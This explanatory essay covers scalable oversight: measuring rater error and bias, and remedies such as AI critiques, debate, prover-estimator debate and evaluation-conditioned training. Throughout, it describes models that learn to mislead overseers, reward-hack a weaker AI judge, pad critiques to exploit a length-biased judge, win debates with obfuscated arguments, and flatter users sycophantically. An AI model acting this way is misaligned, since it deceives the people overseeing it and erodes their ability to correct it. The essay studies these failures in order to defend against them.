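A designer can measure random error by showing people some items twice without telling them, as Liu and colleagues propose for comparisons. If slips are independent and happen with probability ρ, a person's two verdicts on an item match with probability (1 − ρ)² + ρ², so a match rate of 82% suggests a slip rate of about 10%. The two showings should be far enough apart that people don't remember their first verdict.

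To find a bias, the designer changes one feature of an item, keeps everything else the same, and shows each version to a randomly chosen group of raters. The change might be the order of two answers, padding that adds length but no information, or the opinion the user states in the prompt. If 45% of raters choose answer B when the user states no view and 60% choose it when the user agrees with B, the user's stated opinion has raised B's share by 15 percentage points. Order is easy to change on its own, but tone is harder because rewriting an answer to sound less confident can also change what it claims.

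Planted faults, mixed in with outputs known to be sound, measure false acceptances.

The designer can detect manipulable error by repeating the fault test on outputs from successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The test should use faults the model made itself, found by experts or automatic checks, because faults the designer inserts won't come with any text the model has learned to add that makes its faults harder to notice.

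Suppose overseers judge 100 faulty and 100 sound programs before training and again eight weeks later. The second time, they judge programs from both the old model and the new one, in random order. The numbers are invented.

| Programs judged | Faulty ones approved | Sound ones rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, week 1 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% |
| Old model, week 8 | 21 of 100 | 19 of 100 | 80% |
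| New model, week 8 | 35 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 80% |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but the overseers approve many more of the new model's faulty programs. In ordinary use, where perhaps one program in five is faulty, accuracy would rise from 80% to 89% even though approvals of faulty programs would rise from 40 to 70 per thousand programs reviewed.

In week 8 the overseers still judge the old model's programs as they did at the start, so they haven't grown tired or lenient. The new programs arouse less suspicion, whether or not they are sound. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from the table rises from 1.7 to 2.0, so a designer who tracked only sensitivity would also miss the problem.

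Next, someone could look for the cue by rewriting the new model's faulty programs and comments in the old model's plainer style, leaving the faults in place. If approvals fall back to about 20, the style was misleading people. If they stay near 35, the faults have probably become harder to see.

Small tests can't settle this question, because a gap of 15 points would arise by chance about 19% of the time with 30 faulty programs in each group, compared with about 2% of the time with 100.

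### Matching remedies to errors

| Error | Sign in the tests | Remedies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Different verdicts on repeated items | More raters, more time, confidence weighting | Pooling works if errors are independent; weighting did slightly better than plain voting in one human trial |
| Fixed bias | Choices change with an irrelevant cue | Random order, hiding the user's opinion, separating the prompt's author from the rater | Random order is routine; the other two seem untested as remedies |
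| Fatigue | Overseers miss more planted faults late in a session | Breaks, rotation, planted faults with feedback | Feedback helped in one small coding study; breaks and rotation seem untested in AI oversight |
| Manipulable error | Overseers miss more faults from later checkpoints | Critiques, decomposition, debate, evaluation-conditioned training | Some gains, with mixed results for debate |

Hiring more raters and giving them more time per label both reduce random error, but the same budget pays for both. If 80% of careful raters would choose answer A, cutting the slip rate from 20% to 10% improves an estimate of that share about as much as doubling the number of labels, so asking raters to slow down is worthwhile only if it halves their slips without doubling the time per label.

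Confidence weighting gives more say to raters who are surer of their answer. If errors are independent and stated confidence p is accurate, the best weight for a vote is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is 90% sure gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is 70% sure gets 0.85.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with people who had read two AI models argue over a factual question. Confidence-weighted votes by small groups were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for plain majority votes. Those percentages fit 72 groups, in which case weighting changed the score by two groups. More confident judgments were still more likely to be right. Individual judgments were right about 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time among the 28% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of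 100.

Weighting votes by confidence backfires when the cue that misleads raters also makes them more confident. Suppose that two of five raters fall for a polished wrong answer and are 90% confident, while the other three check the facts and are 70% confident. A plain vote picks the right answer by three to two, but weighting each vote by the log-odds of the rater's confidence picks the wrong one by 4.4 to 2.5.

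Shuffling the answers corrects for a bias towards one position. Hiding the user's opinion from raters is less reliable, since an answer that begins "You're right" reveals it. It also makes some answers harder to judge, such as one that corrects a misconception the rater can't see. If people share the mistaken beliefs in the prompts they write, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, it makes sense to have someone else rate the answers, but an independent rater may know less about what the prompt's writer needed. Where the cue can't be hidden, a developer can adjust the scores, for instance with the penalty for agreement, provided someone can tell when the user is wrong.

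For fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise signs of tiredness, and adding deliberate friction to an agent's interface at important moments. They base these recommendations on research into older kinds of automation and don't test them on people who supervise agents. Planting faults also addresses the problem by making faults less rare, and telling overseers which ones they missed may keep them alert. The planted faults have to vary, or overseers will learn to recognise them.

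Adding raters to a biased process also makes a developer more confident in the mistake. Suppose nine out of ten raters prefer answer B. If each rater is right 70% of the time, independently, and both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, B has a 99.9% chance of being right. But if the comparison is misleading and each rater is right only 40% of the time, B has a 4% chance. The developer can't tell from the vote count which case applies. Filtering out inconsistent raters or correcting the loss for random flips won't help either, because the labels may be perfectly consistent.

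### Giving the overseer an easier question

When the model has learned to produce whatever misleads overseers, better averaging of their judgments helps little. An alternative is to have an AI critic make specific claims about the model's output and ask overseers to judge those. An engineer who can't find the flaw in 2,000 lines of code may be able to confirm the critic's claim that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input.

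*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems. Invented problems matter most when real ones are rare. If one output in twenty is faulty, and a critic objects to 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, about two thirds of its objections are wrong. An overseer who learns this may start to dismiss the critic's objections.

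Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with AI judges, using programming problems and abstract puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critique worked better than letting the proposer defend its own answer. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

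The other two pairings showed no gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did much less checking of its own after receiving the critic's view, which it treated as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a designer can measure beforehand whether the critic is more accurate than the overseer and whether the overseer still does its own checking.

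Decomposition splits a hard judgment into parts that people can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large code change. A reviewer claims that one function gives the wrong result, the coder traces through the function, and the reviewer challenges one step that calls a library. A person then only has to check which version of the library is installed.

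Combining the results for each part is harder. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods have no good way of combining evidence that shares a source. Suppose ten experiments each favour the conclusion that a system is safe by three to one. If they are independent, the combined odds are about 59,000 to one. If all ten depend on the same flawed measurement, the odds may be no better than three to one. An overseer could judge every experiment correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion by treating them as independent.

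### Debate in front of human judges

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an AI safety method in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The method assumes that a judge who can't answer a question alone can still tell which side argues better, and that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It also requires an opponent skilled enough to expose the lie.

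Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for an assigned statement over three short turns, and chose again. For each technology, the researchers recruited similar numbers of people who initially believed the true statement and people who initially believed the false one.

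Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single model argued for one answer and took questions.

I read these results as moderately good news for debate. Only the debate group improved significantly, but its final nine-point lead over the consultancy group could be chance, with about 80 or 90 people in each. The debate group also started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Accuracy also rose in two more groups that read debates before discussing them, from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, though neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests.

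The discussion that followed barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% for groups of people talking among themselves and from 54.3% to 57.1% for people talking with two AI models. Roughly four in ten individual judgments were still wrong after a debate, which is a lot for training data. The debaters weren't trained to beat these judges, so the trial can't show how well debate works when they are.

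Earlier trials give some idea of how human judges go wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) examined 161 wrong verdicts out of 953. In debates, judges usually erred because the debater with the correct answer performed poorly, often by choosing the wrong quotations. Better debaters might fix that. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a cause that is harder to fix. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition, which an opponent can argue against but can't remove. Recchia and colleagues showed people short arguments for each answer and found that seeing both sides doesn't guarantee better judgment.

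### Blind spots in the AI assistants

Replacing or supporting human judges with AI models can raise accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds reached as much as 78.5%. But AI judges also make mistakes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on logic problems in which its strongest AI judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw.

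Adding AI judges can help very little, as with Kohli's panel. The best panel of three in *SLMJury* (2026) scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Discussion among judges can make their answers worse. Carro and colleagues gave members of AI panels true or false beliefs about a topic and had them deliberate. When all three members were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those in a wrong minority corrected themselves 18% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, the figures were 19% and 26%. The reversal was statistically clear only in panels of seven.

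Adding a critic can keep an AI judge accurate for longer, though the critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems for the approval of a weaker AI judge that never saw the reference answers. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. When the same model also trained as a critic, rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Solution accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

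In early experiments without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but sometimes left too little room for a clear explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Part of the protection may also come from slower learning, since debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. That would delay exploitation but wouldn't explain the higher peak. The judge was an AI model throughout, and a person's weaknesses are harder to list and limit.

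### Arguments too complicated to refute

A dishonest debater can also win by making its argument too hard to check. It splits a simple false claim into many difficult subclaims, at least one of which is false. The honest opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which emerged in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low or too high. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

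Suppose that a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. In ordinary debate, the opponent would have to name the false one, with a 1% chance of guessing correctly. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong, and if the subclaims are treated as independent, the whole claim has only a 37% chance of being true.

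The same caution can lead the protocol to reject honest arguments. If a true conclusion needs all 100 subclaims, raising the probability of one from 99% to 100% gains the prover almost nothing. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims must not greatly change the truth of the conclusion. A programmer could meet this requirement with enough overlapping tests that no single one matters much. Without stability, the protocol errs towards rejection, but an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average, using not much more computation than the prover. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

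In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play both roles on questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't reliably survive training. That may be right, but they started with one-billion-parameter models and trained for at most 100 rounds, so the test provides little evidence about models that can construct and assess a long argument.

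### Guarantees that need a limit on human error

The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that the human judgments at the end are correct. If people are consistently wrong about a subclaim, the protocol can give the wrong answer without violating its guarantees.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, weakens this assumption. It supposes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. One debater argues that a claim is true, and the opponent may overwrite the human answers to any questions they choose, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the claim wins exactly when some argument for it holds up no matter which answers the opponent overwrites.

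Deciding which questions to count is difficult because people may err on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win will look for questions in that 1%. If the normal error rate is ε and debate makes no question more than k times as common as usual, the error rate in debates is at most kε. With an ε of 1% and a k of 50, it could be as high as 50%. The developer can observe which questions the trained debaters ask, but still has to find out how often people get them wrong. Checking a sample of those questions with more time and expertise would give a partial answer.

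A commenter also objects that if the opponent chooses the set after seeing the claim, it can use the whole allowance on the few answers that matter to that claim. Those answers might cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, in which case even a sound argument would lose.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a guarantee for agents that act repeatedly. Several overseers, human or AI, score each action the agent could take, and a safe default action a₀ such as doing nothing. The system then takes the action a with the highest value of

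$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$$

U is the agent's own score and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The caution level λ goes up after a harmful action and down after a harmless one, by the rule

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, α is the harm rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the step size. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Adding up T steps shows that the average harm rate equals α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT). If a high enough λ always makes the agent choose the safe default, λ can't grow without limit, so any positive value of the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The long-run harm rate is therefore no higher than α, even if the situations are chosen to cause trouble.

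A high enough λ exists only if the overseers' errors are small compared with the differences the overseers are meant to detect. Suppose three overseers' true scores for any harmful action differ from those for the default by at least 4 points in total, and the agent never prefers a harmful action to the default by more than 10 points. A λ of 2.5 is then enough. If every score, including those for the default, can be off by half a point, the measured total can fall to 1, and λ must be 10. If every score can be off by two thirds of a point, the measured total can fall to zero, and no λ is enough.

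Overman and Bayati found harm rates close to the target in text-based games and when weaker overseers supervised a deliberately misaligned coding agent. But the rule counts only observed harm. If people notice half of the harmful actions, a system with a 5% target will settle at an actual harm rate of 10%.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Evaluation-conditioned training keeps the flawed judgments and tells the model about the flaws. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator, such as how easily the evaluator accepts a user's claims. After training, the model gets a description of a better evaluator than any in the training examples. The hope is that the model has learned how its behaviour should depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the better one.

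Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this on sycophancy in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. A small Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting it, where s measured the evaluator's suggestibility and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When the model was used, the description gave the evaluator's suggestibility as 0%.

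| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Because s averages 1, a model without a correct description received the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer as for rejecting it, so it had no incentive to become honest. With the description, it could learn that honesty brought more reward whenever s was below 1. Six of nine training runs produced the intended behaviour, while in the other three the model stayed sycophantic.

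In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it to write for an "unbiased" evaluator. An AI grader judged 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the model was trained without the labels. The model scored 82.0% before any training on slanted articles, so the labels offset only part of the drop.

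Both experiments gave the model accurate descriptions of the bias. A developer who knows that some raters are suggestible could write such a description, but couldn't describe a weakness that nobody has noticed. The method would therefore work best after the tests with varied cues have identified the bias, and developers would need to repeat it if the model found a new one.

### What the AI Security Institute wants to know

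AISI treats systematic human error as a design problem: given raters with known kinds of weakness, what process would still produce a good model? Its research agenda asks, among other things:

- Should developers give less weight to uncertain choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy?
- Does it help to pool ratings, or to let raters discuss an output before they rate it?
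- Does extra time improve ratings enough to make up for having fewer of them, and do people spend it on the right items? Very easy and very hard choices both deserve little time.
- Can people judge an AI system's reliability from surface signs, as they do with human experts, perhaps with tools that inspect the model's internal workings?
- Which questions to a model best reveal whether its answer is right?
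- Do people ignore weaker AI assistants, or follow them too closely?
- If one copy of a strong model points out flaws in another copy's argument, can people tell which is correct?

The human debate trial is relevant to several of these, but it measured how accurately people judged. Nobody trained a model on those judgments to see whether it behaved better, which is the agenda's ultimate question.

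AISI also wants human trials of prover-estimator debate and of cross-examination, an earlier remedy for debaters who win through ambiguous language. It also asks how people who audit AI agents can stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point to other distortions that psychologists know well but have seldom studied in ratings of AI text. For instance, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and a number seen earlier can pull a later estimate towards it. A designer could test for both effects by varying one cue at a time.

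One proposal would combine signal detection theory with adversarial training. Developers would use data from psychology experiments to train one debater to exploit human biases, then have it debate an ordinary model before human judges. The judges would rate the truth of each subclaim and their confidence in that rating. From these ratings, researchers could calculate d′ for the subclaims, along with meta-d′, which measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A third model would flag subclaims likely to trigger a bias, and the system would withhold them or show them with a warning.

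Nobody seems to have tried this experiment yet. It could show which biases a debater can use and whether people know when they are being misled. We can't learn either from a single verdict on the whole debate. The flagging model is the weak point, because it would learn from short laboratory tasks and may not recognise the same bias in a long argument. If it also flags true subclaims, it could make judges suspicious of the honest debater, so the experiment would need to count its false alarms as well as the manipulation it misses.
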